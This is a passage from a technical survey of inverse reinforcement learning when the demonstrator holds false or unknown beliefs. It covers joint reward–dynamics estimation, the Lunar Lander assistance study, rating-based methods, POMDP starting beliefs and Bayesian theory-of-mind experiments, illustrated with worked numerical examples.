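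The first term accounts for an action gaining value when the chooser expects it to lead to better states. The second carries forward the effect of the same change on later decisions. For a reward weight, the feature itself replaces the first term. This definition is circular, like the soft Bellman equation, but the paper proves that repeated calculation converges to a single answer. Each round of the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for the current parameters, calculates these gradients and uses them to update the parameters.

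Suppose the program starts by assuming that the driver from earlier knows his true chance of getting through, 0.9, and has no feelings about ice. It predicts that he will take the icy shortcut on 73 per cent of trips, but he takes it on 12 per cent. Raising his believed chance by one unit would add 10 to the shortcut's value, while raising the reward for ice by one unit would add 1. The program therefore lowers the belief ten times as fast as the reward until the shortcut is worth 6. It ends with a believed chance of 0.60 and a reward for ice of −0.03, which is almost exactly right.

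This is luck, because the answer the program reaches depends on the units in which it measures a probability. If the programmer had stored the chance as a percentage, an increase of one unit would have added only 0.1 to the shortcut's value, and the reward for ice would have moved ten times as fast as the belief. The program would then have ended with a believed chance of 89.7 per cent and a reward for ice of −2.97. Both answers fit the trips perfectly.

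Herman and co-authors avoided this problem in their experiments by assuming that the expert knew the real dynamics, so that θ*_q* equalled θ*ₚ*. Their aim was to learn more from few demonstrations. In their simulation, an expert crosses a map made from a satellite image. Moves go as intended 80 per cent of the time on open ground but only 30 per cent of the time in the forest. An expert who avoids the forest leaves few records of moves there, but the detours are evidence that moving through it is difficult.

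By using that evidence, SERD learned the dynamics more accurately than methods that only counted transitions. It also predicted the expert's behaviour better, on both the original map and a new one. But if the expert were wrongly afraid of the forest, the program would treat that false belief as a fact about the terrain.

### Practice tasks with known rewards

Reddy and colleagues instead estimate beliefs and rewards one after the other. They first watch someone do tasks with known rewards, and use this behaviour to learn the person's internal dynamics model. They then hold that model fixed while inferring the reward in a new task.

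A direct way to do the first step would be to try many candidate models, solve the soft Bellman equation for each, and keep the one that best predicts the person's actions. This is slow, and impractical when the state is continuous, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, adjusts the action values and the beliefs at the same time, by minimising

$$\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}-\log\pi_i(a|s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

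$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\sum_{s'}q(s'|s,a)\left[r_i(s,a,s')+\beta V_i(s')\right]$$

The first sum is small when the action values *Q*ᵢ for each task *i* predict what the person did in that task. The second penalises action values that don't satisfy the soft Bellman equation, given the task's known reward *r*ᵢ and the beliefs *q*, which are the same for all tasks. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the action values can match the behaviour without corresponding to any beliefs.

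When the state is continuous, the algorithm checks the equation only at states and actions sampled from random play. It also usually assumes that the person expects each action to have only one possible result. This would exclude the driver's belief that he has a 0.6 chance of getting through.

One practice task isn't enough for a program to learn what a person expects the controls to do. Suppose a woman steers a robot with unlabelled buttons and always wants it in the top right corner. Any button she presses can be explained by assuming she expects it to send the robot straight to that corner. If she also steers the robot to other places, and presses the same button whenever the target is to the right, the program can infer that she expects this button to move the robot right.

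In the earlier example with ten states and three actions, a policy supplies 20 numbers and the dynamics contain 270 unknowns. Without further restrictions, the observer would need at least 14 tasks.

Reddy and colleagues also try restricting the beliefs. They assume that the person may be wrong about which action does what, but not about what is possible:

$$q(s'|s,a)=\sum_c p(s'|s,c)\,f(c|s,a)$$

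Here *f*(*c*|*s*,*a*) is the probability that someone who chooses *a* expects the effect that *c* really has. In the example, this restriction reduces the unknowns from 270 to 60, which three tasks could determine. It suits someone who has mixed up the buttons, but not a driver who thinks the car can stop instantly on ice, because no action has that effect.

A test of the method used simulated users who steer around a grid of 49 squares, any of which can be the target. The users have four buttons and are wrong about what the buttons do. The estimates of their beliefs became more accurate with more practice tasks. The restriction helped when a user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square.

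In another simulation, the user thinks that arrow keys set an object's velocity, when they actually set its acceleration, so the user keeps overshooting the target. A classic psychological study found that real people also tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. The method recovered the simulated user's belief that an object stops moving when nothing pushes it.

Standard IRL had failed to recover accurate rewards from users with mixed-up buttons, but it succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it the internal model they had learned from the practice tasks. A version of SERD that estimated the internal model and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues see this as consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and their own algorithm also usually fails to learn the right internal model if it isn't given the rewards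 in the practice tasks.

The method therefore depends on those tasks. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2018) doubted that it would often apply to IRL, because it needs someone whose reward is unknown, who is badly wrong about the dynamics and who is willing to demonstrate several other tasks. The reviewer also asked how anyone would get a real person to pursue a prescribed reward, which is a serious difficulty. If the woman with the robot also wants to finish quickly, and the prescribed reward ignores speed, the program will wrongly attribute her haste to a false belief about the dynamics and carry that mistake over to the next task.

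### Twelve people play Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues then tried the first stage on people. Twelve volunteers played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. After a short practice, each volunteer played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varied order.

The game's physics has seven adjustable settings, including engine power and game speed. The program searched for settings under which the players' actions would have been nearly optimal. Speed mattered much more than the other six, and the learned model ran slower than the real game. The players flew as though they underestimated gravity, and they often hit the ground.

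To help a player, the program worked out where the player would expect a keypress to send the spacecraft, then fired whichever engine would actually take it closest to that point. It didn't need to know the landing site. With this help, players' rate of successful landings was significantly higher and their crash rate significantly lower (p < 0.0001 for both). Their own ratings, on a 7-point agreement scale, also improved.

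| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| The game carried out my intended actions | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Each player received help based on a model fitted to earlier players' flights. A model later fitted to the player's own flights came out the same, so whatever made the players fly badly was common to all of them.

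The people playing Lunar Lander may have been slow to choose the right action rather than wrong about the game's speed. The NIPS reviewer raised this possibility about the users in the grid experiment, but those users were simulations with false beliefs built in. A human player who knows exactly how fast the game runs, but takes half a second to find the right key, will also fly as though the game were slower.

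The help would benefit players who are merely slow as well as those with false beliefs about the dynamics, so its success doesn't show which they are. It reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Reddy and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through. Pausing the game and asking players where the spacecraft will be a second later could distinguish the slow players from the mistaken ones, because false beliefs should lead to wrong answers even when there is no time pressure.

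Someone who only wants to help the players land doesn't need to know which explanation is correct. Knowing this matters more for predicting what would improve their flying, since telling players the true speed would help only those who were wrong about it. The experiment also didn't infer an unknown reward from a real person. Another reviewer suggested that a simple way to try this would be to have the players do something else with the spacecraft, such as hover.

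### Rating a robot with a false belief about it

Many people can't demonstrate a task but can say whether a robot did it well. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer both rewards and beliefs from such ratings. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood, so it cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. The owner, who doesn't know about the problem, gives it a low rating. A program that assumes the owner knows will infer that the owner would rather have the robot stuck in the living room than working elsewhere.

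Their method, GeReL, assumes that a person has an ideal policy for the robot in mind, based on what the person wants and thinks the robot can do. The expected rating of a sequence of *n* actions is

$$\hat g=g_{\max}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t|s_t)\right)^{1/n}$$

where *g*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible rating and π is the softmax policy that follows from the person's rewards and beliefs. If the robot takes two actions, to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating out of 10 is 10 times the square root of 0.36, or 6. The root prevents the formula from marking a sequence down just for being long. GeReL starts with a prior over the reward weights and another over the beliefs, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

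Gong and Zhang simulated people with false beliefs about a robot on a grid that had a large reward in one corner and a large penalty in another. Some of these people thought that the "up" action moved the robot down and the "down" action moved it up. If such a person wants the robot at the top, they will approve when it moves down, and a program that assumes their beliefs are correct will conclude that they want it at the bottom. Gong and Zhang also ran a user study in which they changed people's beliefs about a coffee-fetching robot by changing its appearance. They report that their method, GeReL, recovered the true preferences better than a version of SERD and two methods that assumed correct beliefs, and that ignoring false beliefs could produce the opposite of what a person wanted.

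This looks better than the joint estimation that Reddy and colleagues tried, but ratings don't remove the underlying ambiguity. In the formula, a rating depends on rewards and beliefs only through the policy, so even unlimited ratings could reveal no more than the policy. Only priors and restrictions on the reward can separate rewards from beliefs. A grid with one good corner and one bad one has an unusually simple reward, whereas Reddy and colleagues let every square have its own reward. This may partly explain the difference in results.

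### A prior on how accurate the beliefs are

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer specify how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be. Their method chooses the reward and the beliefs that maximise the average, over the recorded steps, of

$$\log\pi(a|s)+\lambda\log q(s'|s,a)$$

The first term is high when the reward and beliefs explain the expert's actions. The second is high when what happened next was likely under those beliefs. The weight λ represents the observer's confidence that the expert understands the environment. When λ is zero, the beliefs can be anything that helps explain the actions, while a very large λ forces them to match the records, as they would under rational expectations.

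Suppose an observer applies this to the driver, knowing that he has no feelings about ice and that he got through on 90 per cent of his recorded icy trips. The belief the observer infers then moves gradually from the one that best explains the driver's choices to the one that best predicts his results.

| λ | Inferred belief about the chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 68% |
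| 100 | 85% |
| No limit | 90% |

But if the observer doesn't know how the driver feels about ice, the first term can reach its maximum whatever the driver believes, because some reward for ice will always compensate. The second term then determines which belief the observer infers, and it is highest at 90 per cent. For any positive λ, however small, the observer will conclude that the driver knows the odds and that ice has a reward of −3 for him. An observer might choose a small λ to leave plenty of room for false beliefs, but with a reward this flexible, that has the same effect as assuming rational expectations.

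When the reward is less flexible, λ makes a difference. Wei and colleagues simulated an expert who crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach the top right corner, the only square with a high reward. They express the reward as each square's probability of being the target, so the correct answer gives the corner 100 per cent. Their method gave it 21 per cent with λ at 0.001, 43 per cent at 0.5 and 41 per cent at 10. The usual approach, which first fits the dynamics to the records and then infers the reward, gave it 36 per cent.

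With the smallest λ, the method also inferred that the expert believed it could move diagonally, which the grid doesn't allow. Most of these diagonal moves led towards the goal. Wei and colleagues explain that the method can account for an action by inferring either a higher reward or a more optimistic belief about where the action leads. A larger λ reduced this false optimism. But the simulated expert's beliefs were correct, so a prior favouring correct beliefs was bound to help.

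They mainly wanted to train robots from limited data. With a large λ, the inferred dynamics must match the recorded data but can vary where there is none. The method tends to infer dynamics in which untried actions turn out badly, since this helps explain why the expert avoided them. A robot that plans with these dynamics is cautious in unfamiliar conditions. In tests with three simulated walking or hopping robots and three datasets for each, their algorithms did best in six of the nine cases and came close to the best in two more.

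A robot benefits from caution, but dynamics chosen to make it cautious needn't resemble anyone's beliefs. For example, an expert who always takes the same route to work may have no opinion about other routes. Wei and colleagues leave to future work the search for priors that suit people with biased beliefs.

### Do beliefs about dynamics change people's feedback?

All these methods assume that what people believe about the dynamics affects what they do or how they judge a machine. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this by changing people's beliefs about the environment in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them students at Arizona State University. Dandekar and co-authors had found in 2025 that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities, rather than its environment, affect which of its behaviours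 they prefer.

Participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted to fetch a cookie without falling into holes. The shortest routes passed right beside the holes. Everyone had the same goal, but half the participants saw a map of dry grass and the other half saw a map of ice and snow. The researchers then told each person, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw the elf move, so they couldn't learn from the results.

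After rating how likely the elf was to slip, participants chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to change its plan. The researchers compared the resulting routes with the best routes for stable and for slippery ground. The instructions changed participants' beliefs about slipping, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. This held for all three kinds of feedback and on both maps.

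As Shaheen and colleagues point out, a program that ignores such beliefs may conclude that people who avoid a safe shortcut like long routes.

The trial randomised the instructions, not the beliefs, so its conclusion needs an exclusion restriction similar to the one for the homeowner's flood forecast. The instructions must have affected people's feedback only by changing their beliefs about the ground. Some participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about which routes the researchers wanted. To prevent this, the researchers described the ground without telling anyone which route to choose, but the description began with "Relax" when the ground was stable and "BE CAREFUL!" when it was slippery.

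## What starting belief should be given to someone who cannot see everything?

The people who planned the elf's route could see where it stood and where the holes were, and disagreed only about how it would move. Often, though, the chooser can't see the current state. A doctor can't see an infection directly, and someone looking for her keys doesn't know which room the keys are in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such people as acting on a belief about the hidden state. To learn what they want, the observer has to reconstruct that belief, which requires assuming what they believed at the start.

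### Rebuilding a belief from a record

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. At each step, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 if the box is empty, and disappears with probability 0.05 if it is full. The animal can't see inside, but each box shows a colour, and a redder colour means food is more likely to be inside.

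Suppose the animal starts by giving the first box an even chance of holding food. The observer updates this belief in two steps, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls prediction and correction. Prediction accounts for possible changes since the last step. Food in the box remains with probability 0.95, and food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15, so the belief becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 55 per cent. Correction accounts for the clue, which is the box's colour. If the box now shows a colour that is twice as likely with food inside as without, the odds change from 55 to 45 to 110 to 45, and the belief rises to 71 per cent.

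The observer then uses the probabilities in the reconstructed belief to calculate an action's expected reward. Food gives the animal a reward of 1, and pressing the button that opens a box reduces that reward by 0.3, so the expected reward for opening this box is 0.71 − 0.3 = 0.41. If the observer had assumed a starting belief of 10 per cent instead, the same step and colour would give a belief of 37 per cent, and the expected reward would be only 0.07. An animal that opened the box eagerly would then seem to like food more, or to mind pressing the button less, than it does.

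Choi and Kim brought this reconstruction into IRL. Their observer knows the dynamics, the clue probabilities, the discount factor, the starting belief and everything else in the POMDP except the reward. The chooser plans with the same model and always takes the best action. The observer receives either the chooser's whole policy or records of her actions and clues, and every record begins from the same starting belief.

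When the observer has records of the chooser's behaviour, the method guesses a reward, computes the best policy for it, compares that policy with the behaviour, and revises the guess. The comparison uses the discounted totals of the reward's features, each weighted by the belief at the time. The program uses the starting belief both to add up the chooser's totals and to work out what she should have done. An observer who has the whole policy still needs the starting belief, because the method checks that the policy is optimal only at a sample of the beliefs the chooser could reach from it.

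One of Choi and Kim's test problems has a tiger behind one door and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. A chooser who starts with a belief of 50 per cent for each side is 85 per cent sure after one growl and 97 per cent sure after two from the same side. She then opens the other door. Their program used her policy to recover a reward function that reproduces this behaviour. It set the reward for listening at 0 instead of −1, because it is designed to favour reward functions with many zeros, but reward shaping converts this function into an equivalent one with the correct value for listening.

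The program had the right starting belief. Suppose instead that the chooser begins every game 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the right, when it is equally likely to be on either side. One growl from the right makes her 97 per cent sure, so she opens the left door. An observer who assumes she started at 50 per cent thinks she was only 85 per cent sure when she opened it. Opening the door at 85 per cent is the best choice only if the penalty for meeting the tiger is about 34 or less, given the same prize, the same penalty for listening and Choi and Kim's discount factor of 0.75. The observer therefore concludes that she minds meeting the tiger less than she does.

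The mistake can stay hidden even in games where the growls come from the left and she waits for three growls before opening the right door. An observer who lets the penalty differ between the doors can fit these games too, for example with a penalty of 10 for a tiger behind the left door and 300 for one behind the right.

### The price of not looking

The starting belief matters most when someone acts before getting any clues. Suppose a woman has to open one of two doors. The correct one pays 10 and the wrong one costs 30. She can also pay *c* for a perfect look behind both doors, which guarantees her the 10. If she thinks her preferred door is correct with probability *p*, opening it at once is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), and looking first is worth 10 − *c*. If she always takes the better option and opens the door without looking, then

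$$10p-30(1-p)\ge 10-c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\ge 40(1-p)$$

An observer who assumes her starting belief is uniform sets *p* to 0.5 and concludes that a look costs her at least 20. If she was in fact 95 per cent sure, her choice implies only that a look costs her at least 2.

Suppose looking really costs her 3. She was right not to look, because opening the door at once was worth 8 to her and looking was worth 7. If she later faces two doors she knows nothing about, she'll look, since guessing is worth −10. The observer who put the cost at 20 or more will expect her to guess, and a machine that relied on this estimate wouldn't offer her information she would gladly pay for.

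If she had been free to decline to guess and receive nothing, the observer could have caught the mistake. A guess at even odds loses 10 on average, so she would have declined at those odds. An observer who knows the payoffs could then infer from her guess that *p* was at least 0.75.

### When later clues correct the start

Suppose she also hears some free clues before she decides. Each clue is correct 85 per cent of the time, and they all point to the door she opens. The table shows the lowest cost of looking consistent with her choice.

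| Free clues heard | If she started at 50% | If she started at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

After three clues, the observer's choice of starting belief hardly matters, so in a long record a wrong choice distorts the early decisions but has little effect on later ones. Many short records don't have this benefit. Choi and Kim sampled 2,000 records for each of their experiments with recorded behaviour, and a wrong starting belief would have affected the beginning of all 2,000 in the same way.

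Control theorists study this as filter stability, where a filter is the rule that updates the belief. McDonald and Yüksel (2018), in *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability*, give conditions under which sufficiently informative clues correct a wrong starting belief. A changing world also helps. In the food-box example, any gap between two beliefs about the first box shrinks by a fifth at every step, even if the animal ignores the colours, because old food disappears and new food arrives. After ten steps, about a tenth of the gap remains. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) combines both effects to show that, under certain conditions, the influence of the starting belief fades exponentially.

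The convergence rate in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) is the same for all assumed starting beliefs only if they allow everything that the true one allows. If the observer gives a door no chance of being correct, Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the strength of each clue, so the probability stays at zero whatever the clues are.

These results also assume that the observer updates the belief with the right dynamics and clue probabilities. An error in either is repeated at every update. Wu and colleagues made their simulated animal wrongly believe that food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 and disappeared with probability 0.1. If there are no clues and nobody opens the box, the true chance of food settles at 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75 per cent, but the animal's belief settles at 67 per cent.

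Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, put a limit on how far such errors can build up. They study a program that learns a reward from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour and has to estimate the hidden states with an imperfect model. If each step adds an error of at most *e*, the expected error in the belief after *t* steps is at most

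$$e\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

provided α is below 1. Here κ_P measures how similar the chances of each next state are from different present states, and κ_Φ how similar the chances of each clue are, with 1 meaning identical. When α is 0.5, the error never exceeds twice what a single step adds. Zolnouri and Cayci then show how the remaining error in the beliefs passes into the recovered reward.

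The condition on α is hard to meet. For the first food box, κ_P is 0.2, so α is below 1 only if the clues are very poor. A clue with two possible values would have to be correct less than about 54 per cent of the time. Beliefs may still behave well when the condition fails, but the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a wrong starting belief, because Zolnouri and Cayci assume the program knows the true starting probabilities.

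### Six possible starting beliefs

When the record is short, the observer has to choose the person's starting belief with some care. Suppose a caretaker puts a prize behind the left door each morning. Every hour, an assistant moves it to the right door with probability 0.1 if it is behind the left, or back to the left with probability 0.2 if it is behind the right. A woman arrives after two hours and opens the left door without looking. She is 95 per cent sure the prize is there, though she says 90 when asked.

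| Starting belief the observer uses | Chance that the left door is correct | Lowest cost of a look |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 20 |
| Long-run distribution | 67% | 13.3 |
| True frequency at the hour she arrives | 83% | 6.8 |
| Her stated belief | 90% | 4 |
| Her actual belief | 95% | 2 |
| The observer's own, having seen the prize on the left | 100% | 0 |

The true frequency would suit a woman who had come at this hour many times and seen where the prize was. This is the case for rational expectations again, and it is weak for a newcomer. The long-run distribution would suit someone who knows how the assistant moves the prize but doesn't know when the caretaker put it out. It is also a natural choice when a record begins partway through an ongoing process. But it depends on whose dynamics the observer uses, as the 75 and 67 per cent for the food box show, and on what the chooser has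 been doing. An animal that keeps emptying a box will find food there at a lower rate than either figure.

The starting belief should depend on what the chooser has had the chance to see, which may differ from what the observer has seen. Suppose a camera has just shown the assistant moving the prize to the right, and the woman opens the left door. An observer who assumes she knows about the move has to conclude that she wanted to lose 30 or strongly prefers the left door. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) covers the opposite case, in which experts know more about the environment than the program learning from them.

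In this example, asking her gets closer than any other guess, but only because she answered almost accurately. The remaining option is to infer her belief from her behaviour, which requires other information. If the observer knew that looking lowers her reward by 3, he could infer from her choice that she was at least 92.5 per cent sure. Wu and colleagues estimate a chooser's beliefs together with her rewards, as do Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*.

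Sometimes the observer can avoid picking a starting belief by beginning the record when the chooser must know the state. Once the animal has opened a box and taken any food, it knows the box is empty, so its later beliefs about that box don't depend on what it believed at first.

### Uniform over what?

A uniform starting belief depends on how the observer lists the possibilities, as it did with rain and drizzle, and this can change the recovered utility. For example, a woman has left her phone in one of four rooms, either the kitchen on the ground floor or one of three offices upstairs. She has time to search only one room before a meeting, and finding the phone is worth 12 to her. Over many such days, she is as likely to choose the kitchen as any one of the offices.

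Two observers both assume that she has no idea where the phone is. The first lists the rooms and gives each a probability of 1/4. Searching any room is then worth 3, and her choices are what the model predicts, so this observer infers that she has no particular feelings about the kitchen. The second lists the floors, gives each a probability of 1/2, and splits the upper floor's probability equally among its offices. The kitchen now has a probability of 1/2 and each office 1/6, so searching the kitchen should be worth 6 and searching an office 2. Since she doesn't favour the kitchen, this observer infers that she dislikes going there by 4 units.

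Both models fit her choices perfectly, so to choose between the lists an observer needs to know how she divides the possibilities. If she remembers only that she had the phone before or after she climbed the stairs, the list of floors may be closer to her thinking. Someone who has never been in the building and sees four doors on a plan has more reason to count rooms.

In a simulation, the designer sets the probability of each starting state, and this determines the right starting belief. One of Choi and Kim's test problems is a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The agent knows that it starts in one of the other three with equal probability, so its uniform belief correctly gives each of them 1/3 and the goal 0. A modeller who knew only that there were four squares would have given each 1/4.

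### What newer methods assume

Most of the later methods keep Choi and Kim's assumption. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) and its 2023 version reconstruct the expert's beliefs in the same way and set the starting belief equal to the true distribution of starting states. They improve on earlier methods by handling problems with tens of thousands of states and by letting the observer add rules about the task, such as never leaving the road on the way to the target. These rules make up for some of the information the program lacks, but they don't describe what the expert believes.

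In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) criticise Choi and Kim for needing the transition probabilities to compute beliefs. Their own method replaces the belief with a small memory that records progress through the task, such as whether a robot has fetched the coffee it must deliver. But their formal set-up still gives the program everything except the reward, including the distribution of starting states.

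Some researchers have dropped other parts of the assumption. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies agents who decide when to stop collecting evidence, and recovers their costs without knowing how accurate their clues are. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) learns the distribution of starting states from recorded behaviour instead of taking it as given. The learned distribution is useful to a program that needs to plan, but it is still an estimate of the true frequencies, so it would be wrong about what the woman at the doors believed for the same reason as before.

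We can't learn from Choi and Kim's experiments how much a wrong starting belief would matter in practice. They varied the number of records and the features that made up the reward, but always gave the simulated expert and the program the same starting belief. In the tiger problem, a uniform belief also matches the true frequencies, because the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. A more informative version would put the tiger on the right in, say, 70 per cent of games, give some of the experts a false belief about that figure, and compare the rewards that the program recovers under each starting belief.

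## Can starting beliefs and goals be inferred together?

An observer who doesn't know someone's starting beliefs can consider many possibilities and use the person's behaviour to judge which are more likely. The idea comes from psychology, where "theory of mind" means the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled how people guess a character's goal from its path through a maze, but assumed that the character knew the whole maze. Their *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011) modelled people as inferring beliefs and desires together.

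### The student and the food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) ran the fullest test of this model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. They showed 16 people animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one scene, he leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. The Mexican truck hasn't come that day. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck.

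In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his belief by Bayes' rule, pays a small cost for each step and makes softmax choices. The observer gives every combination of starting belief *b*₀ and utilities *u* a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability of each action the student took:

$$P(b_0,u\mid a_1,\dots,a_T)\propto P(b_0,u)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid b_t,u)$$

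Here *b*ₜ is the belief he would hold at step *t* if he had started from *b*₀ and seen what was visible along the way. The result is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to each combination of belief and desire.

Baker and colleagues used a roughly uniform prior over starting beliefs, which differs from uniform imputation. Under uniform imputation, the observer assumes that the student gives the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck and an empty spot a probability of 1/3 each, and keeps that assumption whatever he does. With a uniform prior over beliefs, the observer allows that the student may be sure of any of the three or hold any belief in between. The observer's average guess still starts at 1/3 for each, but the observer can revise it after seeing where the student walks.

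The walk reveals less than viewers' confident answers suggest. Say that each leg of the detour costs the student 1, that he won't eat Lebanese food, and that he likes Mexican food Δ units more than Korean. If he gives the Mexican truck a probability of *m*, checking is better than going straight to the Korean truck by

$$m(\Delta+1)-2$$

This is 0.5 if *m* is 1/2 and Δ is 4, and also if *m* is 1/4 and Δ is 9. With σ equal to 1, he checks on 62 per cent of days in either case, and is equally likely to turn back when he sees the Lebanese truck. The detour makes both explanations more likely than one in which he doesn't care for Mexican food or thinks he has no chance of finding it. But it can't change their relative probabilities, which still depend on the observer's prior. The observer could distinguish them by watching how far he will walk to a Mexican truck he can already see.

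### How well the model matched people's judgments

Viewers rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot. The table shows how closely four models matched the viewers' average ratings across 73 scenes.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires inferred together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows which trucks are there | 0.72 | −0.02 |
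| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The true-belief model assumes the student already knows what is behind the building, so it can only treat his trip there and back as a mistake. It can't explain why viewers thought he was looking for a truck that wasn't there, and its errors about his beliefs also make it worse at predicting viewers' ratings of his desires.

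The last row is a reason for caution, because a formula with ten fitted weights, based mainly on which way the student moved, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the joint model did. The formula did worse on desires, though, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters. The joint model's 0.91 for desires also comes mostly from differences between seven broad types of scene. Within each type, its predictions about desires were almost unrelated to viewers' ratings.

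Viewers could infer little from some scenes. When the student went straight to the Korean truck, they couldn't clearly rank the other two or tell what he had expected in the far spot. When he checked the far spot, found it empty and came back, he had evidently hoped for something better, but he could have wanted either of the missing trucks. Viewers could tell which one he wanted only when he saw the Lebanese truck and rejected it.

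In a second experiment, 176 people knew which of three food carts a character preferred and had to infer the carts' locations from the character's search. The joint model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the true-belief model.

All these figures measure agreement with human judges. The student is a triangle on a screen, with no real beliefs to check the judges' answers against. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to act rationally even in situations where those others don't.

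### The closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* adds another possible explanation for a detour, the desire to avoid temptation. In one scene, a character takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe instead of a shorter one past a doughnut shop. The long route passes a noodle shop, which is closed. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have feared giving in to the doughnuts.

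Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. A person who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If the character knows he discounts this way, he can foresee that he will choose the doughnuts once he is near them, and stay away.

The program considers the character's utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise together, with a uniform prior on each. Its conclusion about whether he likes noodles therefore depends on what he believed. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, the walk is most likely if he likes noodles a lot. But the walk is no evidence about his taste for noodles if he didn't think the shop was open, because his taste would then have made no difference to the walk.

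Forty people wrote their own explanations of this scene, and the researchers sorted them into four categories. The model and the people agreed on the three leading categories. Explanations based on false beliefs or on preferences among the restaurants scored higher than those based on temptation. Other subjects saw the same route after learning that the character knew all about the restaurants and seeing him go to the cafe twice before. They instead rated avoiding temptation highest.

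A second walk could also help. If the noodle shop has closed for good and the character has seen this, wanting noodles is no longer a reason to take the long route, but avoiding doughnuts still is.

In another experiment, the character ended up at a doughnut shop on two days out of three. Even so, 54 per cent of 50 subjects thought he preferred the cafe, close to the model's probability of 59 per cent. But the margin of error was seven points, so the subjects may have been evenly split.

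### Inferring what a forager believes

Neuroscientists want to know what an animal believes so that they can look for signs of those beliefs in its brain. Inverse rational control assumes that the animal acts optimally for a POMDP whose parameters may be wrong. Wu and colleagues estimate those parameters together with the animal's rewards and costs, using expectation–maximisation. The program starts with a guess at all the parameters and calculates how probable each sequence of beliefs was, given the recorded clues and actions. It then adjusts the parameters to make the record more likely, averaging over those sequences, and repeats both steps. Each round improves the fit, but the program may stop at parameters that fit better than similar values without being the best overall.

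They tested this on their simulated animal, which had two food boxes and false beliefs about how often food appeared and disappeared in them. Moving one place reduced its reward by 0.2, and resting between the boxes added 0.2. From 5,000 time steps, the program approximately recovered the animal's parameters, and its estimates of the animal's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. But it overestimated the animal's optimism about food, and offset this by overestimating the penalty for pressing the button that opens a box. A new simulated animal with these slightly wrong parameters behaved much like the original.

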